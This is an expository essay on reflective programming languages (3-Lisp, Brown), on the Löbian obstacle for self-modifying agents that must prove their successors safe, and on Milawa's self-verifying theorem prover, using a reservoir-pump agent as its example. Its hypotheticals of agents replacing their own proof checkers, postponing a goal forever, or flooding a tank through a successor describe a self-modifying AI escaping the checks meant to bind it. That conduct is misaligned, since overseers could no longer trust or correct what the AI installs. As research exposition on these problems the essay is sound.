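Smith's repaired dialect, 2-Lisp, replaces evaluation with simplification. Simplifying any structure s produces a structure in normal form that designates the same thing as s. In symbols, Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s), where Ψ is simplification and Φ is designation. A structure is in normal form if it means and does the same thing in every context, has no side effects, and simplifies to itself. For example, (+ 1 2) simplifies to 3, and '2 simplifies to '2. A program must use an explicit "down" operator to get from a quoted structure to what it designates, and an "up" operator to get back.

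This lets a designer state that two differently written procedures designate the same function, but it doesn't give 2-Lisp a way to check. Smith acknowledged that no algorithm can decide this in general. A builder comparing a program with its successor faces the same limit.

### The tower of interpreters

3-Lisp adds access to the interpreter. The pump program runs at level 0, and the interpreter that runs it is at level 1. That interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program, run by an identical interpreter at level 2, and so on without end. Each level has its own environment and continuation.

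Users can define reflective procedures. When the pump program calls one, the procedure's body runs at level 1, as part of the interpreter. The procedure receives the unprocessed expressions from the call, along with the environment and continuation the interpreter was using. This supplies the causal connection from the process to its description. The connection also runs in the other direction, because the procedure is running inside the interpreter and so determines what the pump program does next. It can pass a different value to the continuation, or end the computation by ignoring the continuation. The procedure has its own environment and continuation, so running it doesn't by itself alter the ones it is examining.

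A real machine can't run infinitely many interpreters. In *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, des Rivières and Smith (1984) note that it doesn't need to, because for any program that reflects to a finite depth, all the interpreters above some level only run the interpreter's own code. Their implementation starts by running the user's program directly. When the program calls a reflective procedure, the implementation constructs the state that the next interpreter up would have had if it had been running all along, and continues from there.

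Deciding when to shift back down is harder. Des Rivières and Smith warn that a user's code that has run inside an interpreter may have left behind a "time bomb" that goes off later. The pump program would run the same risk if it let a draft of its successor run reflective procedures and then assumed everything was back to normal.

Smith claimed that the theory of reference made reflection easier to design. He held that reflection is simple to build on a Lisp with clean semantics, and that a reflective version of an ordinary Lisp would be more complicated and harder to understand, though he did not say it would be impossible.

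The theory shaped how 3-Lisp's interpreter does addition. Suppose it is processing (+ x 3) and x is 2. Just before adding, its variables designate two structures, a stored procedure for + and a list containing the numerals 2 and 3. Applying one structure to the other would be a mistake, because addition requires the function and numbers they stand for. So the interpreter applies the "down" operator to both, adds, and applies "up" to the result.

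### Brown and its two operations

In "Reification: Reflection without Metaphysics" (1984), Friedman and Wand proposed to get the same abilities from two operations. Reification turns the interpreter's current expression, environment and continuation into data that the program can handle. Reflection, in their narrower use of the word, puts such data back into the interpreter and runs it.

*The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes a language called Brown, which has one primitive for each operation. The primitive "make-reifier" produces procedures that receive the interpreter's state, and "meaning" restarts an interpreter from a given state. The following program, adapted from one of theirs, adds a new kind of expression to Brown that gives the sum of another expression and a fixed number.

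```
(set! plus-fixed
  (make-reifier
    (lambda (args env next)
      (meaning (car args) env
        (lambda (value)
          (next (+ value (car (cdr args)))))))))
```

Here "lambda" makes a procedure with the listed inputs, (car args) is the first item in the list args, and (car (cdr args)) is the second. Suppose x is 4 and the interpreter is evaluating (* '2 (plus-fixed x 3)). The 2 has a quote mark because Brown would otherwise look it up as a name, but the 3 doesn't need one because plus-fixed never evaluates it.

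1. On reaching the call, the interpreter reifies its state. Now args is the list (x 3), env is the environment in which x is 4, and next is the rest of the computation, which will double whatever it receives.
2. The call to "meaning" starts an interpreter on the expression x, with env as its environment and the inner procedure as its continuation.
3. That interpreter looks up x, finds 4, and passes it to the inner procedure as value.
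4. The inner procedure takes the 3 from args, adds it to 4, and passes 7 to next, which doubles it to 14.

Wand and Friedman define assignment and "if" in the same way, and show that even "lambda" doesn't have to be built in. None of these definitions depends on whether the numeral 3 designates an abstract number.

### What the model without a tower got wrong

The 1984 model had no tower and kept track of only one continuation at a time. Wand and Friedman later noticed that its two operations, reifying the program's state and calling "meaning", were not symmetric. If a program reified its state and then called "meaning", the call replaced the continuation of the reifying procedure's body, so the model could use an arbitrary continuation there without affecting the result. But if a program called "meaning" first and the new computation then reified its state, the continuation in force at the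 call to "meaning" was lost, and the arbitrary one could affect the result.

For example, the pump program might use "meaning" to try out a draft scheduler so that it can compare the draft's schedule with its own. Suppose the draft calls a reifying procedure that ignores the continuation it receives and returns "no schedule". In the model without a tower, this answer goes to the arbitrary continuation, and the comparison never happens because nothing recorded where the pump program had stopped.

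Wand and Friedman fixed this by adding a metacontinuation, which is in effect a list of the continuations of all the interpreters waiting above the current one. Here κ is the current continuation, μ is the metacontinuation, and (κ, μ) is the list made by adding κ to the front of μ.

- **Reflection:** start the new interpreter with its own continuation and with (κ, μ) as its metacontinuation.
- **Reification:** if the metacontinuation is (κ, μ), run the procedure's body with continuation κ and metacontinuation μ.

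The first operation puts a continuation on the list and the second takes it off, so each undoes the other. The draft's "no schedule" now returns to the point at which the pump program called "meaning", and the comparison goes ahead. Wand and Friedman define the list as an endless series of loops that each read an expression, evaluate it and print the result, so Brown also has a tower, but only one interpreter in it is ever active.

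The metacontinuation doesn't protect the pump program from a hostile draft. The body of a reifying procedure runs in the pump program's place, so it can call another reifying procedure and end the pump program's computation as well.

### Which parts needed a theory of reference

Brown gives programs access to the interpreter's state, a causal connection in both directions and a tower without any account of what symbols designate, which suggests that none of these features needs such an account. Brown also ignores the difference between numerals and numbers, which counts against a strong reading of Smith's design claim. For example, the Brown program plus-fixed takes the numeral 3 from the text of a call and adds it directly to a value, where 3-Lisp would first need the "down" operator.

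The distinction between an expression and its value was harder to avoid. An ordinary Brown procedure evaluates whatever it receives, but the three inputs to a reifying procedure are already values, so it would evaluate them once too often. In their earlier work, Wand and Friedman had wrapped the values in quotes, but they couldn't do this in Brown because they wanted to define quotation itself by reification. Instead they bound the values to three names and passed the names, so that evaluating a name produced the right value. Smith's "up" and "down" operators are meant to prevent this kind of confusion. Wand and Friedman dealt with it using a programming convention that refers only to things inside the machine.

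The part of Smith's theory about reference to things outside the machine contributed much less to 3-Lisp. In his 1984 paper, Smith sets sensors and manipulators aside and assumes that structures designate things in the world. Nothing in 3-Lisp connects the symbol "tank_3" to a tank, so a rewritten driver that counts tanks from zero would cause no error there either.

Smith also argued more generally that without designation, nobody can call an interpreter correct or incoherent. One could still compare the interpreter with a specification or prove that it always halts, but neither check shows whether the specification itself makes sense. For example, an ordinary Lisp that evaluates (+ 1 '2) to 3 does exactly what its specification requires, and to object, one needs a view about what '2 stands for. The result is harmless in most programs, but in programs that handle their own code, treating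 an expression as its value leads to the extra evaluation that Brown had to prevent.

The two languages also differ in how much of the interpreter they expose. 3-Lisp programs can recover essentially all of the interpreter's text. Smith pointed out that even renaming a variable in the interpreter therefore produces a different language. Wand and Friedman deliberately restricted this access in their language. For a self-modifying agent this is a practical choice, because the less of the interpreter its other code can access, the more freely the agent can rewrite the interpreter without breaking that code.

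Brown has no theory of reference, but Wand and Friedman gave it a mathematical semantics that maps each expression to a function of the environment, continuation and metacontinuation. Smith had not yet worked out such equations for 3-Lisp, and he thought this style of semantics unsuitable because it erased the differences between levels of designation. Demers and Malenfant (1995), in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*, say it can't fully describe reflection because it requires the meaning of a whole expression to depend only on the meanings of its parts, and reflection breaks that requirement.

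### What later designers kept

Up to the mid-1990s, most designers followed Brown. Muller was an exception, designing M-Lisp as a simpler 2-Lisp. Demers and Malenfant report that Brown and its successors completely avoided the questions about designation that 2-Lisp had raised, and that functional programmers knew Smith mainly for the tower. Blond, one of Brown's successors, corrected a flaw in its treatment of environments. In object-oriented programming, the Metaobject Protocol of the Common Lisp Object System let programs change how the system carries out procedure calls, and des Rivières showed that the protocol contained a hidden tower.

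In a logic programming language such as Prolog, a program that reasons about other programs can confuse their variables with its own terms and so reach absurd conclusions. Some designers prevented this with a type system that keeps the two apart. Like Brown's convention, this type system separates code from descriptions of code, but it does not relate either to things outside the program, such as tanks.

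These choices are weak evidence against Smith, since designers also cared about speed, and Demers and Malenfant blame inefficiency for much of what reflective languages left out. In *Computational Reflections*, a late manuscript with a foreword dated November 2024, Smith judges that his repairs of the 1980s did not go deep enough. He had planned a fourth dialect to deal with the representation of things outside the machine, but never completed it.

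The manuscript includes a case that such a dialect might have addressed. The philosopher John Haugeland was once registered as a student in a course he was teaching. If a university's database identifies students by student number and instructors by personnel number, it may show that the instructor is not among the students, and a program that assigns classrooms may count one chair too many. The fault is easy to describe in terms of designation, since two identifiers refer to one man. But to correct it, someone has to discover that the identifiers match and record this in the database, and an ordinary table of matching identifiers is enough for the recording.

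Neither team built the same reflective language on both kinds of base and compared the effort, so Smith's claim about ease of design remains untested. We can learn even less from the comparison about how an agent should judge its successor, because neither language checks whether a change is an improvement. A user of 3-Lisp or Brown can redefine "if" so that it always takes the wrong branch, and the pump program will then open valves into full tanks.

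## Agents that must prove their successors safe

In 3-Lisp and Brown, a program can change its interpreter whether or not the change is an improvement. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a far stricter agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft that MIRI published. Their agent takes an action, including building a successor, only when it has proved that the action leads to its goal. Yudkowsky explains the title in the post that announced the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent tiles if its way of deciding leads it to approve successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats, but the most straightforward version of their agent does not tile.

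### The rule and the missing step

Suppose the pump program is an agent of this kind. Its goal, written Goal, is that tank_3 never overflows. It reasons in a theory F that includes Peano arithmetic and a description of the reservoir. Do₀(b) means that the present program performs action b, and Do₁(b) means that its successor does. The program's rule is:

Perform b only if F ⊢ Do₀(b) → Goal.

The successor has the same rule with Do₁ in place of Do₀. Let c be the action of installing the successor. The program may perform c only if it proves Do₀(c) → Goal, and the natural way to prove this is from the successor's rule.

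1. F ⊢ Do₀(c) → (Do₁(b₁) or … or Do₁(bₙ)). Once installed, the successor performs some action from a finite list.
2. F ⊢ Do₁(b) → Prov(Do₁(b) → Goal), for each b on the list. The program establishes this by reading the successor's source code.
3. F ⊢ Prov(Do₁(b) → Goal) → (Do₁(b) → Goal), for each b on the list.
4. F ⊢ Do₁(b) → Goal, by lines 2 and 3.
5. F ⊢ Do₀(c) → Goal, by lines 1 and 4.

Line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema for F. By Löb's theorem, F proves it only if F already proves Do₁(b) → Goal, which is line 4. So the successor's rule contributes nothing to the argument, and the program would have to prove line 4 separately for every action on the list. But the successor was meant to find schedules that the present program hasn't thought of.

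One action on the list opens a valve into a full tank. F proves that this makes the tank overflow, so F can prove line 4 for this action only by proving that the successor won't take it. Suppose the successor would open the valve if it ever found a proof in F that doing so achieves the goal. If it won't open the valve, then no such proof exists, so F must be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the successor won't open the valve. If the successor's search has a time limit, F can prove whether the successor will open the valve by simulating the search, but then the present program does all of its successor's work in advance.

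A less demanding rule has the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give their agent a fallback action, which for the pump program might be to leave the valves alone. A component that the agent doesn't trust may suggest another action a after an observation o, along with a proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback),

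where EU is expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent checks the proof and performs a if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback. A participant in a forum discussion, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, calls this kind of agent a "meliorizer", because it only tries to improve on a given policy.

Since EU is an average, the agent can be unsure about rainfall or even about whether its hardware will survive until the next observation, but this doesn't help with the proof about the successor. To install a successor of the same design, the agent has to show that whatever the successor does is at least as good as the successor's own fallback, which again requires the soundness schema. If both agents reason in F and F proves the relevant instances, then by Löb's theorem F also proves that every action available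 to the successor is at least as good as the fallback.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They still expect self-improving systems to use it to reason about source code, where a system may want very high confidence in some property of its next version.

### Counting down through stronger theories

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the theory the builder starts from, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because "Prov" in the derivation now means provability in T₆, and line 3 is an axiom of T₇. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because no theory in the sequence proves its own soundness.

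Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as T₀. They note that all the theories are consistent under the assumption mathematicians usually make to prove ZFC consistent. But the agent can rewrite itself only seven times, because the seventh successor reasons in T₀ and can't use this argument to approve another.

Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939, adding a theory's consistency to its axioms, then the consistency of the result, and continuing past every finite stage. Ordinals number the later stages, starting with ω, the first after all the finite ones. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that if each stage adds a suitable soundness schema, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage. This doesn't provide a method for discovering truths, because a program has to describe each infinite stage before using it, and recognizing a correct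 description can be as hard as recognizing the truths.

Turing's and Feferman's sequences move to stronger theories, but each successor in a chain of agents must reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. The chain must end because the ordinals indexing these theories decrease, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Suppose the first agent reasons in T_ω, which has the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ for any n, such as a million. That successor has at most a million rewrites left.

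The limit on rewrites is not much of a practical problem, because a builder could begin with n = 10^100 and no machine will rewrite itself that many times. The axioms all follow one pattern, so a short program can list them. The builder would have to believe that the theory at that level is sound, but anyone who believes that T₀ is sound, and that adding a true soundness schema keeps a theory sound, is already committed to this.

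A more serious problem is that an agent can never approve a successor at or above its own level. It also can't rely on other machines at its own level. If two pump stations both run programs that reason in T₁₀₀, neither can act on the other's report of a proof without checking the proof.

Truth predicates give another version of the same hierarchy. The agent has a predicate "True" for the sentences of its successor's language, with Tarski's rules for compound sentences, and it can use mathematical induction on statements that contain "True". It can then prove by induction on the length of proofs that everything the successor proves is true, because the axioms are true and each rule of inference preserves truth. This one statement gives the agent every instance of the soundness schema. But the successor's language doesn't contain that predicate, so its own successor must have a still poorer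 language, and the predicates run out just as the numbered theories do.

### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for chains of agents with no last member. Weaver (2013) reports in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* that they found two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's power to prove things falls below a fixed level. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. Yudkowsky's post describes the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed.

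One construction replaces the fixed level, such as 7, with a parameter κ that stands for an unspecified number and goes down by one with each successor. In a forum discussion of the method, one reader thought the chain must effectively be finite, because the nth agent would eventually discover that κ is not greater than n. The reply was that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so each one can approve the next.

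This works only because κ has no definite value. Repeatedly subtracting one from an ordinary number eventually reaches zero, so an endless countdown has to start from one of the infinite numbers found in non-standard models. But any finite part of the countdown also makes sense for ordinary numbers, if κ is large enough, so the agents never run into a contradiction.

Another kind of endless chain uses theories whose theorems are all true of the ordinary natural numbers. Fallenstein and Soares report a sequence in which each Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, restricted to statements of the form "for every time t, P(t)", where a program can check P(t) for any given t. "Tank_3 never overflows" has this form if the agent can simulate the tank. The index increases with each successor, so it never runs out.

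A builder can get such a sequence, despite Gödel's theorem, by giving each theory an axiom that implies the next one's consistency under a condition. Let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent." If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ proves case by case that none of those numbers codes such a proof, and therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This gives Tₙ the required part of the soundness schema, because a consistent theory can't prove a false statement of the required form.

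It remains to show that the theories themselves are consistent.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that the first proof of a contradiction has code m.
2. The condition in Tₘ's extra axiom is then false, so the axiom is true and Tₘ is consistent. That makes the extra axiom of Tₘ₋₁ true, and so on down to T₀.
3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.
4. Now suppose T₀ were in fact inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by checking the proof of the contradiction, and by line 3 it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it could do so only if it were inconsistent.

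So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and so is every Tₙ by the same argument. The chain never stops at an ordinary number. But none of these theories can rule out that some infinite number codes a contradiction in ZFC, so within each theory it remains possible that the chain stops at such a number.

"Never" statements cover more than one might expect. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can use such a sequence to maximize a total of rewards over endless time, if it discounts later rewards enough for the total to be finite. Let γₜ be the weight on rewards at time t, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent has to show that, for all numbers N and M,

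Σ_{t≤N} γₜ·EU(o, a, t) + Σ_{t>N} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤M} γₜ·EU(o, fallback, t).

The left side counts a's rewards up to time N and the greatest possible reward at every later time. The right side counts the fallback's rewards up to time M. If the inequality holds for every N and M, then a's total is at least as great as the fallback's. If a program can compute the weights, their sum and the expected utilities as rational numbers, it can also check the inequality for any particular N and M, so the comparison has the form these theories can handle.

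### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver begins with an easier problem than approving a successor. A machine M may open a valve once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in F, the same theory that M uses. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M knows that A is provable in F, but without the soundness schema it can't infer A. M has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

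Weaver shows that the obvious repair, letting Prov(A) license any action that A licenses, doesn't go far enough. M might prove "A or Prov(A)" without proving either half. It might also prove that F proves A(n) for every number n, without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. For example, A(n) could be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. F can show that each such statement is provable, since either a mechanical check confirms it or F is inconsistent and proves everything. But F can't prove that A(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Telling M to ignore "Prov" wherever it occurs would be worse, because deleting the word makes some theorems false.

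Weaver considers adding a truth predicate but rejects the idea. Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that covers its own language, and a predicate that covers only the original language doesn't apply to proofs that use the predicate itself.

Weaver uses assertibility instead of truth. A sentence A is assertible, written □A, if it has a perfect rational justification. Assertibility behaves like truth in several ways. For example, "A or B" is assertible if and only if at least one of A and B is, and "for every n, A(n)" is assertible if and only if every instance is. If A → B and A are assertible, so is B. A rule called capture leads from A to □A. The reverse rule, release, would lead from □A to A. Weaver doesn't adopt release as an axiom because that would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that used release. He also doesn't assume "A or not A" for sentences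 that contain □.

These omissions keep the liar paradox out. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L. By capture, L is assertible. But L implies that it isn't, so the supposition fails and we have "not L".
2. With release, □L would imply L, which contradicts "not L". So L would not be assertible.
3. That is exactly what L states, so L would hold after all, and the system would be inconsistent.

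Without release the argument ends at line 1. The system proves "not L" but can't go on to prove that L is not assertible.

Weaver's system proves, as a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible. He adds a "box rule", under which □A ("A is assertible") permits any action that A permits. M can therefore act on the assistant's report that A is provable, because Prov(A) implies □A. In the awkward case, "A or Prov(A)" implies "A or □A", and □A follows by capture, the principle that A implies □A.

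The builder still needs a reason to let a machine act on □A. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, no matter how many boxes are put in front. Consistency alone isn't enough, because if someone starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The rules for □ even allow every sentence to be assertible. The machine can do without a truth predicate here because its builder has already judged the axioms true.

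Approving a successor is harder, because M has to accept in advance whatever the successor will decide. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the successor think but not act. For the pump program, this could mean letting it rewrite its search for schedules but not the part that checks proofs and moves valves. That would satisfy many builders, since the search takes most of the time. People disagree about whether an agent ever has good reason to replace the checker as well.

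If the second program must act by itself, Weaver weakens what each agent must prove and uses his own version of the countdown. Agent Mᵢ performs an action only if it proves that the action leads to □^κᵢ Goal, which is Goal with κᵢ boxes in front. Each agent's number is one greater than its successor's, so κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. M₁ reasons about M₂ as follows.

1. If M₂ performs an action, the system proves that the action leads to □^κ₂ Goal.
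2. All theorems are assertible, so it is assertible that the action leads to □^κ₂ Goal.
3. By capture, it is also assertible that M₂ performs the action.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □□^κ₂ Goal, which has one more box.
5. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, this is □^κ₁ Goal, as M₁'s own rule requires.

M₁ also needs to know only that M₂ will do something. All the agents reason in the same system, so none is weaker than the one before. But the guarantee about false sentences holds only when the number of boxes is ordinary, and κ₁, which Weaver suggests thinking of as "some unspecified very large number", can't be ordinary if the chain is endless. A builder who saw M₁ prove □^κ₁ Goal would therefore have no clear justification for concluding that the tank is safe.

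### Giving up a condition of Löb's theorem

Löb's proof needs the three derivability conditions and a self-referential sentence, so an agent could escape the theorem if its reasoning violated one of the conditions. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries this approach in logics of knowledge and belief. The most widely used of these logics satisfy all three conditions. For knowledge, they also include the truth rule KA → A (if the agent knows A, then A is true). If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including falsehoods.

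Ahrenbach gives up internal necessitation, which in these logics means that an agent who believes A also believes that it believes A. He requires only that an agent who believes A consider it possible that it knows A. He keeps the truth rule for knowledge, which says that whatever an agent knows is true, and necessitation, which says that an agent knows whatever the logic proves.

This combination fails for the human-like agents Ahrenbach has in mind. He insists that they can form self-referential sentences, so let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know D".

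1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, and so the agent doesn't know D. Hence the agent doesn't know D.
2. That is what D states, so the logic proves D.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows D, which contradicts line 1.

Richard Montague published a version of this argument in 1963. It doesn't use internal necessitation, so giving that up doesn't block the argument. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from his axioms, but the axioms don't include any self-referential sentences, and adding D makes them inconsistent. The argument doesn't apply to belief by itself, since beliefs in Ahrenbach's logics can be false.

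Even a repaired version wouldn't suit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, which acts on proofs in F. Checking a proof is mechanical, so whenever F proves a sentence, F can also prove that it does. A builder can't drop this condition as long as "the agent accepts A" means "F proves A". The agent would have to act on something other than proofs in F, and Ahrenbach doesn't describe how such an agent would judge a successor.

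One could also change the logic. *Tiling Agents*, an early draft posted on an AI alignment forum, keeps a T-schema that the agent can prove for its own language and tolerates the contradictions that follow. If a successor can prove something, so can its parent. But the agent might then take an action that it can prove both will and won't achieve its goal. The author accepted a suggestion to require that the goal be "only true", meaning true and not also false. Tolerating contradictions isn't enough, because Löb's argument about truth doesn't need negation. The logic must also have weaker rules for "if".

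### The procrastination paradox

An agent that can trust its successors may trust them too much. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent reasons like this at every step and never presses the button.

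This also happens in a chain of agents with separate theories. Let Later(n) mean that some agent after agent n presses the button. Agent n waits if it proves Later(n) in its theory Tₙ, and presses otherwise. Suppose each Tₙ proves the full soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.

1. Tₙ proves that if agent n+1 waits, then Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1), so Later(n+1) is true, and so is Later(n).
2. Tₙ proves that if agent n+1 doesn't wait, it presses the button, which also makes Later(n) true.
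3. So Tₙ proves Later(n), and agent n waits.

Since n could be any number, all the agents wait, and Later(n) is false for all of them. So no endless sequence of theories can be sound if each one proves the full soundness schema for the next. The theories may still be consistent, but then they are true only of non-standard numbers, and the button gets pressed at an infinite step that no agent reaches.

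The paradox therefore rules out any endless chain that relies on full soundness. It also rules out giving an agent and its successor the same theory together with the soundness schema, a combination that Löb's theorem already shows to be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which replaces proofs with probabilities, has almost the same problem.

Weaver's endless chain also seems to allow procrastination. His rule lets an agent delegate if it can prove that the next agent will either press the button or activate another agent. Every agent in the chain can prove this, so every agent may delegate, and if they all do, the button never gets pressed.

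A finite hierarchy prevents endless postponement because an agent that starts with T₇ can put off pressing the button only seven times. The agent with T₀ can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The endless sequence with conditional trust also prevents endless postponement, because that trust doesn't cover statements like "someone will eventually press the button", which isn't a "never" statement. Setting a deadline makes the goal checkable, and a sound theory can't prove that the button will be pressed in time if it won't be. If the agent discounts later rewards, it prefers pressing now to waiting.

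Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that reasons in plain ZFC presses the button immediately, because it can't prove that its successor will press it. In this case the Löbian obstacle leads to the right action. A builder who removes the obstacle to allow self-improvement has to check that the agent's goals don't include open-ended tasks it can keep leaving to the next version.

### Whether this agent needs a truth predicate

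Truth does not appear in the derivation of the obstacle. Line 3 needs a soundness instance for one kind of sentence, "if the successor performs b, the goal is achieved", and the builder can write that instance using only "Prov". The numbered theories supply it without a truth predicate. For a goal like "tank_3 never overflows", a proof that the successor's theory is consistent is enough.

A truth predicate alone isn't enough either. Suppose the builder adds "True" to F and makes every instance of the T-schema for F's old sentences an axiom. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so a list like the one for Tarski's thousand sentences can replace "True" throughout the proof. This means F already proved every theorem of the new system that doesn't contain "True". The new system therefore can't prove F's consistency, let alone its soundness. The agent also needs Tarski's rules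 for compound sentences and induction on statements that contain "True".

F can even define truth for sentences up to a fixed level of complexity, which would cover the pump program's goal. But it still can't prove that all its theorems at that level are true, because those sentences include 0 = 1, so such a proof would also establish F's own consistency. The agent is limited by how little F can prove about its own proofs, and being able to express truth doesn't change that.

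For this design, a truth predicate is one option among several. It is useful if the agent can't predict what kinds of sentence its successors will act on, for example because they may restate the goal. With the predicate, one general statement covers every case, but the agent loses strength at each step, as in the numbered hierarchy. If the goal is fixed, the builder can leave the predicate out, but still has to decide whether F's axioms are true of the reservoir. The agent will act on whatever F proves, so a false axiom about tank_3 could lead it to approve a successor that floods the tank.

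## Theorem provers that replace their own proof checkers

A theorem prover is a program that finds or checks formal proofs. Milawa, which Davis built and describes in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), has replaced its own proof checker ten times. Each time, the checker then in use first accepted a proof that the replacement was acceptable. Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because it requires less of a successor than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent does.

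Davis started from the problem that provers able to handle real hardware and software are complicated, and complicated programs have bugs. He lists reasoning errors that developers fixed in seventeen releases of ACL2, a widely used prover, between 1998 and 2009. Some other provers avoid the problem by spelling out every proof in the most basic steps of the logic, but this can be slow. Davis wanted to establish once, in advance, that a prover's shortcuts are safe. He compared having the prover verify itself to asking someone whether they ever lie, and saw little point in it.

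### Eleven checkers

Milawa's first checker, Level 1, accepts only proofs written in primitive steps. It takes about 800 lines of code, few enough for people to read and judge for themselves. Level 2 accepts all the same steps and adds some shortcuts. One of them goes from "A or B" to "B or A", which takes a few lines at Level 1:

1. A or B, which is given.
2. (not A) or A, an instance of a basic rule.
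3. B or A, by the cut rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "(not A) or C". Here C is A.

A more elaborate shortcut, which regroups a statement with four parts, does the work of 126 primitive steps.

Davis first hoped to verify the whole prover with Level 1, but the proof was far too large for his computers. So he used Level 1 to verify Level 2, switched to Level 2, used it to verify Level 3, and so on. He measured the size of proofs in conses, the ordered pairs that Lisp uses to build lists.

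| New checker | Main addition | Theorems proved first | Size of proofs (billions of conses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Simple rules for "or" and "not" | 4,188 | 18.4 |
| Level 3 | Rules about equality and "if" | 815 | 8.0 |
| Level 4 | Assorted supporting rules | 991 | 19.1 |
| Level 5 | Chains of equivalences | 1,071 | 9.3 |
| Level 6 | Splitting a goal into cases | 402 | 3.3 |
| Level 7 | Splitting together with clean-up | 749 | 0.9 |
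| Level 8 | Records of rewriting steps | 1,059 | 6.8 |
| Level 9 | Rewriting by unconditional rules | 2,475 | 1.5 |
| Level 10 | Rewriting by conditional rules | 616 | 60.6 |
| Level 11 | Whole proof strategies | 1,169 | 2.7 |

The proofs total about 131 billion conses but fit into 8.4 gigabytes on disk because they repeat so much. The largest, for a lemma about the fast rewriter in Level 10, has 19.6 billion. Davis checked the whole collection on several computers with several versions of Lisp. The fastest complete run took 19 hours on a laptop, and the slowest took 13 days on a server. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

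The later checkers allow much smaller proofs that take far less time to check. For one lemma, the Level 1 proof has 3.7 billion conses and takes over three hours to check, while the Level 11 proof has 0.8 million conses and takes 13 seconds.

### The theorem behind each switch

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain what Milawa's kernel, the small program around the checker, requires before it will switch. The new checker must be a function that the user has already defined in Milawa's logic, and the kernel accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function always halts. The user must also have proved, with the current checker, what they call the fidelity claim. With the current axioms held fixed, it is roughly:

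For every x, if New(x), then there is a p such that Level1(p) and p has the same conclusion as x.

So whatever the new checker accepts has a Level 1 proof. Since each checker also accepts the primitive steps, the old checker would accept that proof too. This is a form of conservativity, meaning the new system proves nothing in the old language that the old system could not.

To prove the claim for Level 2, Davis wrote a function for each shortcut that builds the corresponding Level 1 proof. For example, one function takes a proof of "A or B" and returns a proof of "B or A". He proved that if a function's input is a valid Level 1 proof, its output is also a valid Level 1 proof and has the right conclusion. He then proved the claim for whole Level 2 proofs by induction on their structure. J Strother Moore, who supervised the thesis, stresses in the talk abstract *Milawa* that nobody has to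 generate the Level 1 proof; Davis proves that it exists.

Even a checker that rejects everything satisfies the fidelity claim, because it never accepts anything that lacks a proof. If Milawa switched to that checker, it could never prove another theorem or switch again.

The switch depends on something like reference at one point. The fidelity claim is about a function in the logic, but the kernel then runs a Lisp program with the same name. If the two differed, the proof could be correct and the installed program could still accept anything. The kernel prevents this by giving Lisp the same definition that it adds to the logic, and by keeping a table of definitions so that nobody can redefine a function later. This requires no theory of reference, but Davis and Myreen consider the link between the program and the logic essential.

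### Why the old checker can prove fidelity but not soundness

Let F be Milawa's logic. The fidelity claim has the form "if the new checker accepts a proof of S, then F proves S". This claim concerns only whether S is provable, not whether it is true. It would hold even if F were inconsistent, because F would then prove everything. F can therefore prove the claim without proving its own consistency, so Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule out such a proof.

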